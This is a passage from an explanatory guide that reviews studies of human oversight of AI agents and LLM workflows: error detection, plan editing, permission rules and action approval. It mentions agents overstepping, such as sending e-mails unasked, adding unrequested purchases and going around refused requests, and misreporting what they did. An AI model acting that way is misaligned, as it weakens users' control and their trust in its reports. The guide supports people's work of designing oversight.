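The code raises 50 alarms, 10 of them false. The model raises 80, which cost €400, and its calls cost another €200. The largest cost is €600 for the ten hours the analyst spends revising the model's criteria. She needs two minutes to check four figures and ten minutes to check a page against the accounts.

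All four checks save more than they cost here, but the last does so only because the writing stage introduces its own errors. Of the 175 faulty commentaries that reach the last check, 165 have correct figures but misleading text. If the writing stage made no errors, the analyst would spend €10,000 on this check to prevent at most €2,000 of losses.

Whether a check is worth using also depends on the cost of a missed error. If that were €50 instead of €200, the code would still be worth using and the model barely so, saving €1,500 at a cost of €1,200, but neither of the analyst's checks would be. A check's value also depends on which checks come before it. Without the two automatic gates before her, the analyst would face 100 errors in the extracted figures instead of 30, and at the same catch rate her check would save about €13,300 instead of €4,000.

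The hardest number to estimate is d. The developer can copy Singh and Pawar's method by altering figures in saved extractions and counting how many each check catches. The test set should also include mistakes the workflow has made, because a check that catches every altered figure may still let 440 through.

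## Reading intermediate outputs for errors

The cost calculation for the gates used guesses for how many errors the analyst would catch, which were 20 of 30 wrong extractions and 100 of 175 faulty pages. She might catch more if she saw more of the work, such as the extracted figures, the calculation and perhaps the model's reasoning at each stage. Several experiments have tested this by giving people a model's steps and counting the mistakes they found. People flagged more than 90% of planted errors in short worked problems, but the rate was sometimes closer to 40% in longer agent runs and in computer code.

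### What the studies count

Suppose the analyst reads 100 extractions, 20 of which contain an error. She flags 15 of the 20, and in 12 of those she points to the figure that is wrong. She also flags 4 of the 80 correct extractions.

| Quantity | What it counts | The analyst's result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Faulty outputs that she flags | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Localisation | Flagged faulty outputs in which she names the right place | 12 of 15 (80%) |
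| False alarms | Correct outputs that she flags | 4 of 80 (5%) |
| Overreliance | Faulty outputs that she accepts | 5 of 20 (25%) |

Localisation rates often exclude errors that nobody flagged, so a rate can be high even when many errors were missed. Of all 20 faulty extractions, the analyst found and located 12 (60%).

*Confidence* is how sure people say they are of their own judgement, usually on a five- or seven-point scale. *Reliance* is harder to define. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat overreliance as a behaviour and trust as an attitude that may lead to it. An analyst can distrust a figure and still pass it on because she is short of time. She can also underrely, rejecting a figure that is correct. Some studies only ask people whether they *would* rely on an output, which measures intention.

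### Three layouts for the same reasoning

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested whether the layout of the reasoning makes a difference. They showed 50 people recruited in university classes the same problems worked out by GPT-5 in six formats. Three of the formats were plain step-by-step reasoning; least-to-most prompting, which breaks a problem into a series of subproblems; and plan-and-solve, in which the model writes a plan before carrying it out.

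The researchers kept only the 27 of 140 problems that GPT-5 got right in all six formats, so that no format could look better just because its answers were better. They then created faulty traces for nine of these problems by planting one error in each trace, either a wrong calculation or a false premise. Participants saw a mixture of faulty and correct traces and had to name the faulty step, answer "no error" or say they could not tell.

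| Format | Flagged a faulty trace | Named the right step | False alarms | Voted most helpful overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 22 of 24 (91.7%) | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 22% |
| Least-to-most | 24 of 26 (92.3%) | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 22% |
| Plan-and-solve | 23 of 24 (95.8%) | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 26% |

The first column counts "could not tell" as a flag, and the second covers only people who picked a step. Participants located the error in 87.5% of all faulty traces with plain steps, 73.1% with least-to-most and 50.0% with plan-and-solve. So people sensed that something was wrong about equally often in each format, but how often they could locate the error varied.

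These cells are small. The gap in false alarms between plain steps and least-to-most amounts to three answers, and by Fisher's exact test a gap that size would turn up about one time in four even if the formats were equally good. The localisation gap between plain steps and plan-and-solve is much harder to attribute to chance, since a gap that size would turn up only about four times in 1,000.

The planted errors themselves could still partly explain the difference between formats. None of the 12 people who found the right step in a plan-and-solve trace chose the right description of the error, while 10 of the 21 who found it with plain steps did. The plan-and-solve errors may have been odd ones. The test also differed somewhat between formats, because the researchers could plant errors in factual questions in only two of the six, one of which was least-to-most.

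Lim and colleagues conclude that people's preferences are a poor guide to what helps them check. The overall vote supports this, although plan-and-solve won by only two votes. People judged better when the question was more specific. When asked which format made wrong steps easiest to detect, 16 of the 50 chose plain steps, more than chose any other format. For finding where the reasoning went wrong, 13 chose least-to-most and 10 chose plain steps, the two formats with the best localisation.

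Dividing the reasoning into labelled parts also did little to help readers see which part mattered. The researchers asked readers which step led most directly to the answer and measured their agreement on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (complete). Agreement was no higher than 0.37 for any format, and it was 0.19 for least-to-most.

The detection rates were probably high largely because the traces averaged only about four steps, the problem was on the same screen, and participants knew that some traces contained an error.

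### Errors in long agent runs

An agent's trace can be far longer than four steps, and much of the evidence is on web pages that the agent visited. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this case, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Microsoft's Magentic-UI, uses a web browser on a person's behalf. It lists its planned steps, describes every action and keeps screenshots. People can edit its plan and approve risky actions, but they have to notice a mistake before they can correct it.

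In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them got the correct answer. Another participant, who was ordering food, read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, although the browser showed two.

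The second study compared three shorter displays, with the full trace still available beside them. A *flowchart* showed the agent's main actions in order. A *citation* display explained the answer in a paragraph with links to screenshots. A *specification* listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met and the agent's assumptions below. Participants judged two wrong results and one correct result with each display.

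| Display | Right about wrong results | Right about correct results | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The percentages in the first column match 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements. Each display had its own set of tasks, so the errors in the specification may have been easier to find. People also spent more than two minutes longer with the specification. The ranking therefore justifies further testing of a list of requirements and assumptions, but supports little beyond that.

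For their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface around the specification, in which clicking a requirement or an assumption took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four results with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the results were wrong.

| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
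| Time to find an error, when people found it | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The gain in accuracy is two judgements out of 48. The time saving is larger, but its margin of uncertainty includes zero. The margin for the rise in confidence among people who had missed an error only just excludes zero. If that rise is real, it's the most worrying of the three results, because someone who feels sure has less reason to look again or ask a colleague.

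Accuracy might have differed more between the two displays outside the laboratory. Participants could use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which works equally well with either display. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday life.

### Errors that leave no sign

A mistake that makes a program stop gets attention without careful reading. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) compared such visible failures with silent ones. Each of the 36 participants used a coding agent to write six small Python functions. The agent's code was correct for two functions, wrong for two others where it failed an automatic check and came with a comment pointing to the problem, and wrong for the last two but passed the check. Participants knew that passing the check guaranteed nothing beyond the basic functions it covered.

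They readily spotted the visible failures but fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

They had not been idle, though. In nearly every case they did some checking of their own. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far it got:

| How far the checking got | Silent defects, out of 71 |
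|---|---|
| The participant did more than run the compulsory check | 65 |
| The extra checking addressed a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| It produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| The participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| The participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes. The biggest drop is between running any check and running a relevant one. One function had to keep a running total of a member's charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, and neither would asking the agent to "check" its code. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should then be zero. To think of that test, a person needs an idea of what could be wrong. In five cases, participants had the revealing output on the screen but did not see what it meant.

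People who knew the subject better fixed more of the silent defects. Self-described beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, whereas experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The advanced group had only seven members, but the pattern is a reason to have the analyst rather than the developer check the extracted figures.

Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second. By then they had seen how their earlier solutions performed. They checked about as much as before but recognised more of the defects. Their confidence stayed almost the same, at 4.1 out of 5.

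A visible failure may also make people more careful for a while. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had seen a correct solution in between. But only six people contributed to the second figure, and the tasks differed, with some much harder than others (the share of defects fixed ranged from 8% to 75%).

If the analyst caught and fixed 39% of the 175 faulty pages in the financial report, her check would avoid losses of about €13,800 and cost €10,000. At the same rate, her check on the extracted figures would avoid about €2,400 and cost €2,000. Both checks would still save money, though the second would save only about €400. The 39% rate is for Python functions, so her own rate on annual accounts could be higher or lower.

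### Errors of omission

The refund defect and the warehouse sale missing from the extraction stage's output are both omissions. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compared omissions with other errors. Each of 800 participants saw one picture, a short text describing a moral situation, and a model's step-by-step explanation of its verdict. Some explanations were sound. Others left out an important step, contradicted themselves, or included a detail that was in neither the picture nor the text.

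| Explanation | Participants who said it contained an error |
|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% |
| Step left out | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

The 15.5% is the false-alarm rate, so omissions raised suspicion only about 24 percentage points above the level for sound explanations, while the other two kinds of error raised it by more than 50. An omission is harder to notice than a contradiction because the reader has to work out what should have been there. Omissions were also the most common error when Park and colleagues examined unaltered output from six models.

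People who noticed an error agreed less with the verdict and trusted the model less. People who missed it gave ratings close to those for a sound explanation (3.1 out of 7 for trust, compared with 3.2). These results don't show whether people trust a model because they missed its error, or check less carefully because they already agree with it.

Wording also seems to affect how often people report errors. Participants reported an error in 40.5% of explanations with confident phrases such as "it is evident that", and in 50.4% of those with tentative words such as "might". These averages appear to include explanations without errors, so confident wording may have reduced false alarms as well as correct reports.

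Moral verdicts can't be checked against a set of correct answers, and some readers may have considered the missing step too obvious to mention, so 39.4% is a rough guide at best to how well an analyst would do with accounts. Models that received the same explanations also missed omissions more often than other errors. They detected 31% of omissions when asked a general question about errors. A prompt that described the kinds of error to look for raised this to 79%, while false alarms stayed at 20%. A prompt aimed only at omissions raised detection to 90% but produced false alarms on half of the sound explanations. Whether a list of possible errors would help human readers as much has not been tested, though it would be easy to try.

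### A reasonable process and a wrong result

In the second Magentic-UI study, participants who accepted a wrong result most often said they did so because the agent's approach seemed reasonable. Half of the 12 participants said something like this. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". Participants were least accurate on wrong results when they used the flowchart, which drew the most attention to the process.

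A sensible plan is some evidence that the result is right, and people also used the plan to find errors, for example when the agent had skipped a step they would have taken. But a sensible plan is only weak evidence that the agent carried out each step properly. An agent that produces the 440 in the financial report might record that it opened the accounts, found revenue for both years and calculated the change. Those steps all belong in a good procedure, but the agent read the wrong table.

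Four participants pointed instead to the presence of evidence. One accepted a wrong result because the display showed "supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". But evidence can be present without supporting the claim. If the display puts a screenshot of the accounts beside the 440, with that number highlighted, the analyst can confirm in a second that the accounts contain it. That only repeats the developer's automatic search, which also found the number. To find the error, she has to read the heading above the number, "Five-year summary", and know why it matters.

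The ticks in the specification carry the same risk. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote the entries by hand, following the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent had wrongly recorded as met still got a tick. They suggest that a column of green ticks may have contributed to the extra confidence in the third study.

### Too much to read

Most participants in the first Magentic-UI study complained that the text, screenshots and plans were too long or repetitive. One said it was hard to go back after missing a point. When several screenshots supported one claim, some people did not open them all. Others checked the parts with easily recognised right answers, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere.

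Shortening the trace may not solve this, because a summary can leave out the one detail that would have revealed the error. Participants ranked the full trace last of the four displays for general preference, but those who also ranked the displays for checking put it first.

People's on-screen behaviour gives some idea of how they cope with a lot of text. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people who used a chatbot to rank survival equipment, summarise a scientific article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had planted false information in the chatbot's answers. For the summary and the trip, they measured overreliance by how much of the false information ended up in people's final work. For the ranking, they compared each person's score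 with and without the chatbot.

They then grouped similar stretches of activity, each 10 to 60 seconds long, and found five patterns associated with high or low overreliance.

- In the trip task, people who relied too much copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and left the text as it was. Those who relied less pasted one to three times and sometimes edited the result.
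- People who began by reading the task carefully tended to rely less on the chatbot. This pattern never appeared in a group with high overreliance.
- In the ranking task, the more dependent users went back to the chatbot's answer for almost every item. The others read it once and then worked through the list on their own.
- When summarising the article, people with low overreliance made small changes at particular places in the text. Those with high overreliance scrolled quickly and pasted long passages near the end.
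- Some people hesitated, asked the chatbot a question and then accepted its false answer anyway.

The last pattern rests on only about nine people, but it has a plausible explanation. These people doubted the false ranking and asked the chatbot about it, but its answers could not settle their doubts because Liu and colleagues had told it to defend the ranking with convincing reasons. An analyst who asks the extraction model to confirm 440 would make the same mistake.

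All five patterns are correlations, so they do not show that slower pasting would make anyone more careful. Every stretch of a person's activity also received that person's score for the whole task. In the coding study, too, activity was a poor sign of good checking. Participants were not typing for 62% of the time they spent on silent defects they fixed, compared with 43% for those they missed. Someone reading a keystroke log could easily mistake thinking for inattention.

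### When explanations do reduce overreliance

Many earlier experiments found that explanations of a model's reasoning left people's overreliance on the model unchanged or increased it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that those experiments covered only a narrow range of cases. It proposes that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain from being right. If reading the explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, many will skip both and accept the answer.

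In two earlier studies, explanations did not save people much work. In one, people answered questions about a passage of text, and the written explanation they were given took about as much effort to read as the passage. In the other, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and the explanation listed the ingredients, whose calories they then had to estimate too.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Mazes suit the argument because following a proposed route is much easier than finding one.

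- In easy mazes, an explanation made no difference to overreliance. In harder ones, people who received an explanation relied less on wrong answers than people who received only the answer.
- Explanations that were easier to understand reduced overreliance more.
- People relied less on wrong answers when a correct one earned them more money.
- When the researchers measured how much people would give up for an explanation, they valued it more in harder mazes and when it was easier to follow.

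So overreliance depends partly on the design of the task. But making a check easier helps only if a wrong result would change the check's outcome. Mazes are unusual in meeting this condition, because anyone who follows a bad route will see that it fails. In the coding study, the automatic check took almost no effort to run, but it missed the silent defects. The ticks in the specification were also quick to read, but they could be wrong.

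This also helps explain the difference between Lim and colleagues' short traces and the Magentic-UI runs. With four plain steps and the problem in view, a reader can redo each step in a few seconds, and a planted error will show. To verify an aquarium price, a person may have to visit the website and repeat much of the agent's work. The explanation then saves little work. The theory predicts that people will either do the task themselves or accept the answer, and participants in the Magentic-UI studies did both.

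For the financial report, the developer can use the same reasoning to choose what to show the analyst. The table covers three errors from the earlier examples.

| What the analyst sees | Profit of 64 instead of 46 | Revenue of 440 instead of 380 | Warehouse gain left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four figures | She has to look up each one | She has to look up each one and know which table to use | Nothing points to it |
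| Each figure beside its line and table heading in the accounts | She can see it at a glance | She can see it if she reads the heading | Nothing points to it |
| The same, plus any conflicting figure for the same year | No change | She sees 440 and 380 side by side | Nothing points to it |

A longer explanation of how the model found the figures would give the analyst more to read without making any of these errors easier to see. The warehouse gain needs a separate check. The developer could have the model list any one-off gains it found, but if the model missed this one, it could write "none found", which would be quick to read but false. It would be safer to have ordinary code search the notes for phrases such as "gain on sale" and show the analyst the matching passages. She would still have to read them, and the search would miss wording that nobody anticipated.

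The developer can also use the faulty extractions from his tests of the automatic gates to measure her catch rate instead of guessing it. With her agreement, he might mix 20 of them, covering all three kinds of error, into her ordinary work without telling her which ones they are, because she'll probably read more carefully than usual if she knows she is taking a test. The share of correct extractions she flags is her false-alarm rate. With only 20 faulty extractions, the estimate is rough. If she finds 12, her true catch rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%, so it is worth repeating the exercise and pooling the results before anyone relies on the figure.

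## Approving and editing plans and steps

In most of the reading experiments, people judged work that a model had already finished. They can also step in earlier, before later steps build on an error. Suppose an agent replaces the four fixed stages that write the financial report. The analyst could edit the agent's plan before the run, correct the assumptions it lists at each phase, approve its steps one at a time, or write rules in advance about what it may do, and each option would expose different faults.

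| Fault | Editing the plan | Editing assumptions | Approving each step | Rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No step looks for one-off gains | She can add one | She can ask for one | She may notice, but some systems don't let her add a step during the run | No help |
| The agent takes 440 from the five-year summary | Visible only if the plan names the table | Visible if the list names the table | Visible if the step shows the table | No help |
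| The agent copies 46 as 64 | Not visible | Not visible | Visible if she compares it with the accounts | No help |
| The agent e-mails the draft to the bank unasked | Visible only if the plan includes the e-mail | Unlikely to be visible | She can refuse | A rule can block it |

As with a finished trace, sensible steps in a plan don't show that the agent will read the right table.

### Repairing the plan or the action

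He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested two of these options in *Plan-Then-Execute*, with 248 people and an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo. The agent wrote a numbered plan, then turned each main step into one action, such as a call to a flight-booking tool. It all ran in a simulation, so nobody spent real money.

Some participants left everything to the agent. Others could edit the plan, review the actions, or both. Reviewing an action meant approving it, asking the agent to change it, or replacing it by hand. Three of the six starting plans had faults. The table shows how often each group got a correct result.

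| Task | Starting plan | No involvement | Plan only | Actions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Faulty | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Faulty | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a television repair | Faulty | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | Correct | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
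| Average | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

The averages do not differ reliably, but the currency and trip tasks show why it matters when people intervene. The currency task required two exchanges, and the plan put both into one step. Because the agent performed only one action per step, it never made the second exchange. People who reviewed only the actions could not add it, and all of them failed. Those who could edit the plan could have fixed this just by splitting the step in two, but only about one in nine ended with a correct result.

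The plan for the trip was fine, but the agent then usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Editing the plan didn't help. Reviewing the actions reliably raised the success rate, but only from about 5% to 22%.

Of 717 runs that started from a plan with the top rating, 235 still gave a wrong result. In nearly half of those, the agent chose the right kind of action but filled in a wrong detail, which someone can catch only by looking at the action itself. In most of the others, the agent failed to produce a valid action at all.

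### Edits that made plans worse

Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. He et al. rated the resulting plans from 1 to 5. Editing raised the currency plan's average rating from 2.0 to about 2.4, but lowered the ratings of the repair, alarm, flight and trip plans. The alarm plan's rating fell most, from 5.0 to 4.3 in the group that could edit only the plan. The success rate in that group was 20 points lower than with no user involvement.

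Three of those four plans started with the top rating, so editing could only keep or lower it. The repair plan had room to improve, but its rating fell from 3.0 to 2.7 in one group and 2.9 in the other. Participants deleted steps 394 times, added them 183 times and split them 126 times. Some complained that the plans were too detailed. Deleting a step that looks redundant may remove a detail the agent needs later, which could explain some of the lower ratings.

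Whether editing helps on balance depends on how often the plan is wrong to begin with. If a share f of plans are faulty, and a person repairs a share a of the faulty plans and spoils a share b of the good ones, the net gain per plan is

f × a − (1 − f) × b.

Suppose the analyst would repair 60% of faulty plans and spoil 5% of good ones. If 10 plans in 100 are faulty, she repairs 6 and spoils 4.5 on average, a net gain of 1.5 plans that hardly justifies her time. If fewer than about 8 in 100 are faulty, she does more harm than good. Editing that improves GPT-3.5-turbo's plans could therefore do harm with a newer model that writes better ones, unless she becomes more careful about what she changes, for instance by editing only when she can name the fault.

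People had trouble telling which plans needed work. He and colleagues asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. For the three faulty plans, their trust matched the plan's quality in only 3% to 27% of cases, depending on the task and group. One participant wrote that they "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". Letting participants edit the plans did not improve the match.

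This measure is harsh, though. It counts trust in the credit card plan as a mistake because the plan was imperfect, yet the agent got the right result from it 78% of the time without help. The currency plan is a clearer test because it failed every time unless somebody changed it. In the two groups that could not edit it, only 11% and 20% of people distrusted it.

Editing plans also made the work more mentally demanding, rushed and frustrating, and reviewing actions took more effort. Both made people less confident in the stage they worked on. Some doubt was reasonable, since about half of all runs ended in a wrong result, though He et al. treat the lower confidence as a drawback.

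### More control, similar results

A list of assumptions falls between a high-level plan and a single action. In *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024) watched 15 people analyse data with ChatGPT. About a third of the 301 prompts were attempts to steer the model, and 36 of them corrected an assumption it made. They then built two tools that show users such assumptions.

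In the *stepwise* tool, the model shows its assumptions and code for one step, and the person can edit them before the model continues. In the *phasewise* tool, the model handles the whole task in three editable phases: its assumptions about the data and the desired output, then a plan, then the code. For the financial report, the phasewise tool might list "2024 revenue comes from the five-year summary" at the start, when the analyst could correct it by typing one line. The stepwise tool would show the assumption beside the calculation that uses it, so she could see its effect, but she would have to stay for the whole run.

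Eighteen people compared the stepwise and phasewise tools with a conversational one, which solves the whole task and then accepts follow-up requests. They felt more in control with the first two tools, and found it easier to intervene, correct mistakes and verify results. But they were no more successful and no faster. With so few people, a modest improvement could have gone undetected.

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) applies the stepwise idea to spreadsheets. It describes PISTA, a Microsoft Excel add-in whose agent runs on Gemini 3.0 Flash. PISTA pauses when the agent changes data or formulas, or makes a decision that affects later steps, rather than at every small operation. At each pause, it shows the formula and the cells the formula reads and writes. The user can then ask a question, edit that step or continue.

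In an earlier trial with eight people, five hesitated to edit because they couldn't predict what would change in later steps. PISTA addresses this by branching. If an edit affects later steps, the agent redoes them in a new version and keeps the old one, so the person can compare the two. Fifteen of the 16 participants in the main study used this feature.

Each participant did one financial task with PISTA and one with a plain version of the same agent, which made all its changes at once and then summarised them.

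| | PISTA | Plain version |
|---|---|---|
| Subtasks completed | 53% | 50% |
| Problems noticed per session | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Average length of a prompt | 13 words | 28 words |
| Coded points in a person's account of what the agent did | 4.4 | 2.9 |

The last two differences are statistically reliable. Participants also sent fewer prompts with PISTA than with the plain version (which averaged 4.00), although the paper gives two different averages for PISTA, 3.18 and 2.19.

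Sabouri and colleagues conclude that meaningful oversight requires people to take part while the agent works, and that participants caught errors they would have missed in a later review. The evidence for the second claim is mostly participants' own reports. They completed about the same share of the subtasks, and one would expect that share to rise if they had caught many more errors that mattered. The study is better evidence that people understood the work and could correct it with less typing. That has some value for an analyst who has to answer questions about a spreadsheet, even if the spreadsheet is no more accurate.

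Greater understanding may also make people less careful. One participant trusted PISTA more, so they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" in checking. Only one person said this, but in the third Magentic-UI study, people who missed an error also felt more confident with the improved display.

### Rules that leave the decision for later

Approving every step takes time, so users may want to settle recurring questions once, before the run. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared this approach with two others. The 113 people in the final sample, all from outside the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of e-mail, travel and errands. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as adding travel insurance to a booking.

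One group approved or refused every action. In another, a model had already cleared eight of the actions, and people decided on the other ten, including all seven excessive ones. The last group wrote four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approving every action | Automated review | Own rules |
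|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests for approval per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest excessive actions. After statistical adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people asked to approve each action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point difference from automated review was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of requests, but it is uncertain whether they saved time compared with approving each action.

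The rules protected people poorly because most of them left the decision to the participant. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most of the excessive actions reached them as approval requests. They approved 133 of those 199 requests. Only 15 excessive actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

Every action in the private information category was excessive, so a rule of "never" would have blocked them all without stopping anything the user had requested. Only 10 of the 35 people chose "never". If all 35 had, the group would have blocked about 54% of excessive actions instead of 40%. But they couldn't have known this when they wrote the rule, and in the other three categories "never" would also have stopped useful work.

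It is less clear why this group approved 67% of the requests about excessive actions, when people who decided on every action approved 40%. They may have felt protected already because they had written a rule, but Yan's data cannot show this. Users may also want some excessive actions. For example, most people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Yan also recruited some of the rules group later, without random assignment, although the result was similar among those who joined earlier.

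All three groups reported a high degree of control. Along with the results for the data-analysis and spreadsheet tools, this is a good reason not to judge whether an intervention works by how much control people feel they have.

The analyst could tell the financial agent "never send anything outside the company", which would stop the unrequested e-mail to the bank. "Ask before sending" would stop it only if she read the agent's request for approval carefully.

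### Approving a step without seeing what led to it

Even a careful reader can only judge what a request shows, and an action that looks harmless may be forbidden because of what happened earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file has an ordinary name, but the agent built it from the individual invoices.

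The researchers asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each, 960 decisions in all. Half of the requests violated the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| What the display showed | Violations approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
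| The same details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all, and the last display only rearranged them. For the invoices, it showed that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that the auditor would receive it if it was sent, leaving the volunteer to judge whether this broke the instructions. The adjusted estimate was 7.9 points fewer violations approved than with the log, but the interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so the rearrangement may have had no effect on approvals.

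It also failed in some of the cases where people most needed help. When a violation depended on a connection across several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 with the log and the same number with the combined statement. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain the connection, and that people may need to see how each file came from the one before.

Volunteers took about twice as long with the fuller displays as with the short description, and found them more demanding. They also refused slightly more legitimate requests. An office where violations are rare would have these drawbacks on nearly every request and seldom benefit. People there might also stop reading carefully, which was less likely among the volunteers because half of the requests they saw were bad.

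The combined statements in the experiment were always correct. In practice, software has to work them out by tracking where each file came from, and in a separate test it detected 89% of the violations. When the same software blocked actions automatically, one small model carried out unauthorised actions in 6 of 120 runs instead of 52, and completed 100 legitimate tasks instead of 104. These results support Hossain and colleagues' proposal to let the software block violations it can recognise and send people the cases where it lacks evidence. They don't show that software does this job better than people, because the two tests used different cases.

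### Why people skip the reasoning they are shown

All of these interventions assume that someone reads what the agent displays. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permissions and oversight, 42.1% said they sometimes skip or cut short their review of an agent's reasoning because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information.

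In the interviews, this seems to reflect a judgement about what an agent is for more than carelessness. One practitioner said that following the reasoning too closely turns "a user benefiting from AI" into "more of a maintainer of AI". Another found the history of an agent's operations hard to validate, and a third had seen the reasoning disappear once the final answer arrived. One person reads nothing when they have three hours to deliver something, and tests the result afterwards.

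The survey respondents could name several ways of overseeing an agent:

- 69.2% interrupt, redirect or stop it while it works.
- 52.3% check the result at the end.
- 50.5% set limits in advance.
- 40.2% let it run with little monitoring.
- 30.8% review changes step by step.

These answers are self-reported, and respondents may overstate how carefully they check. Even so, reviewing every step is the least common practice on this list. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end, so many people may like the idea of checking along the way more than the work it involves. A third of respondents (33.6%) also said they had become less careful about permission requests over time.

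If the analyst will read only a few things, it makes sense to pause the financial agent where she can still fix something and has knowledge the agent lacks. As with the gates in the fixed workflow, that means pausing after the agent has found the figures and before it writes about them. Pausing for her to approve the percentages would mostly add work. Routinely approving a plan that has worked on the last fifty sets of accounts would also add work, and she might break the plan by trying to improve it.

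What the analyst types during the pause also matters. One of the practitioners refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent then stopped asking and carried on by another route. The practitioner could not tell whether the new route respected the refusals. If the analyst only refuses to let the agent open the five-year summary, it may find the same 440 in last year's accounts. She would do better to correct the assumption behind the step by telling the agent to use the restated revenue for 2024, wherever it looks.

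## Tracing a wrong result to the stage that caused it

Some wrong commentaries will get past every gate and approval. Suppose the bank manager asks why the company's sales fell by 5%, when the company reports a rise. The analyst can confirm within minutes that the commentary is wrong. Deciding which of the four stages to repair takes longer, because the mistake could have entered at any of them. Changing the wrong stage may also break something that worked.

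### Replacing an output and rerunning the rest

If the workflow saved each stage's output, the developer and the analyst can find the faulty stage by experiment.

1. They reproduce the failure by running the workflow ten times on the same accounts, with the same prompts and model version. If the page comes out wrong nine times, the fault is easy to study. If it comes out wrong only once, they work from the saved trace of the original run.
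2. The analyst reads the outputs in order and stops at the first wrong one. Here, the extraction stage returned 440 for 2024 revenue.
3. The developer replaces 440 with 380 and changes nothing else.
4. He runs the three later stages ten times from the corrected output and ten times from the original one. He needs the second set for comparison, because the later stages also vary and a page could come right by chance.
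5. If the page is right every time with 380 and never with 440, the extraction stage caused the failure and the later stages work when they receive the right figures. If the page is still wrong with 380, a later stage has a fault of its own, and they return to step 2 with the new trace.

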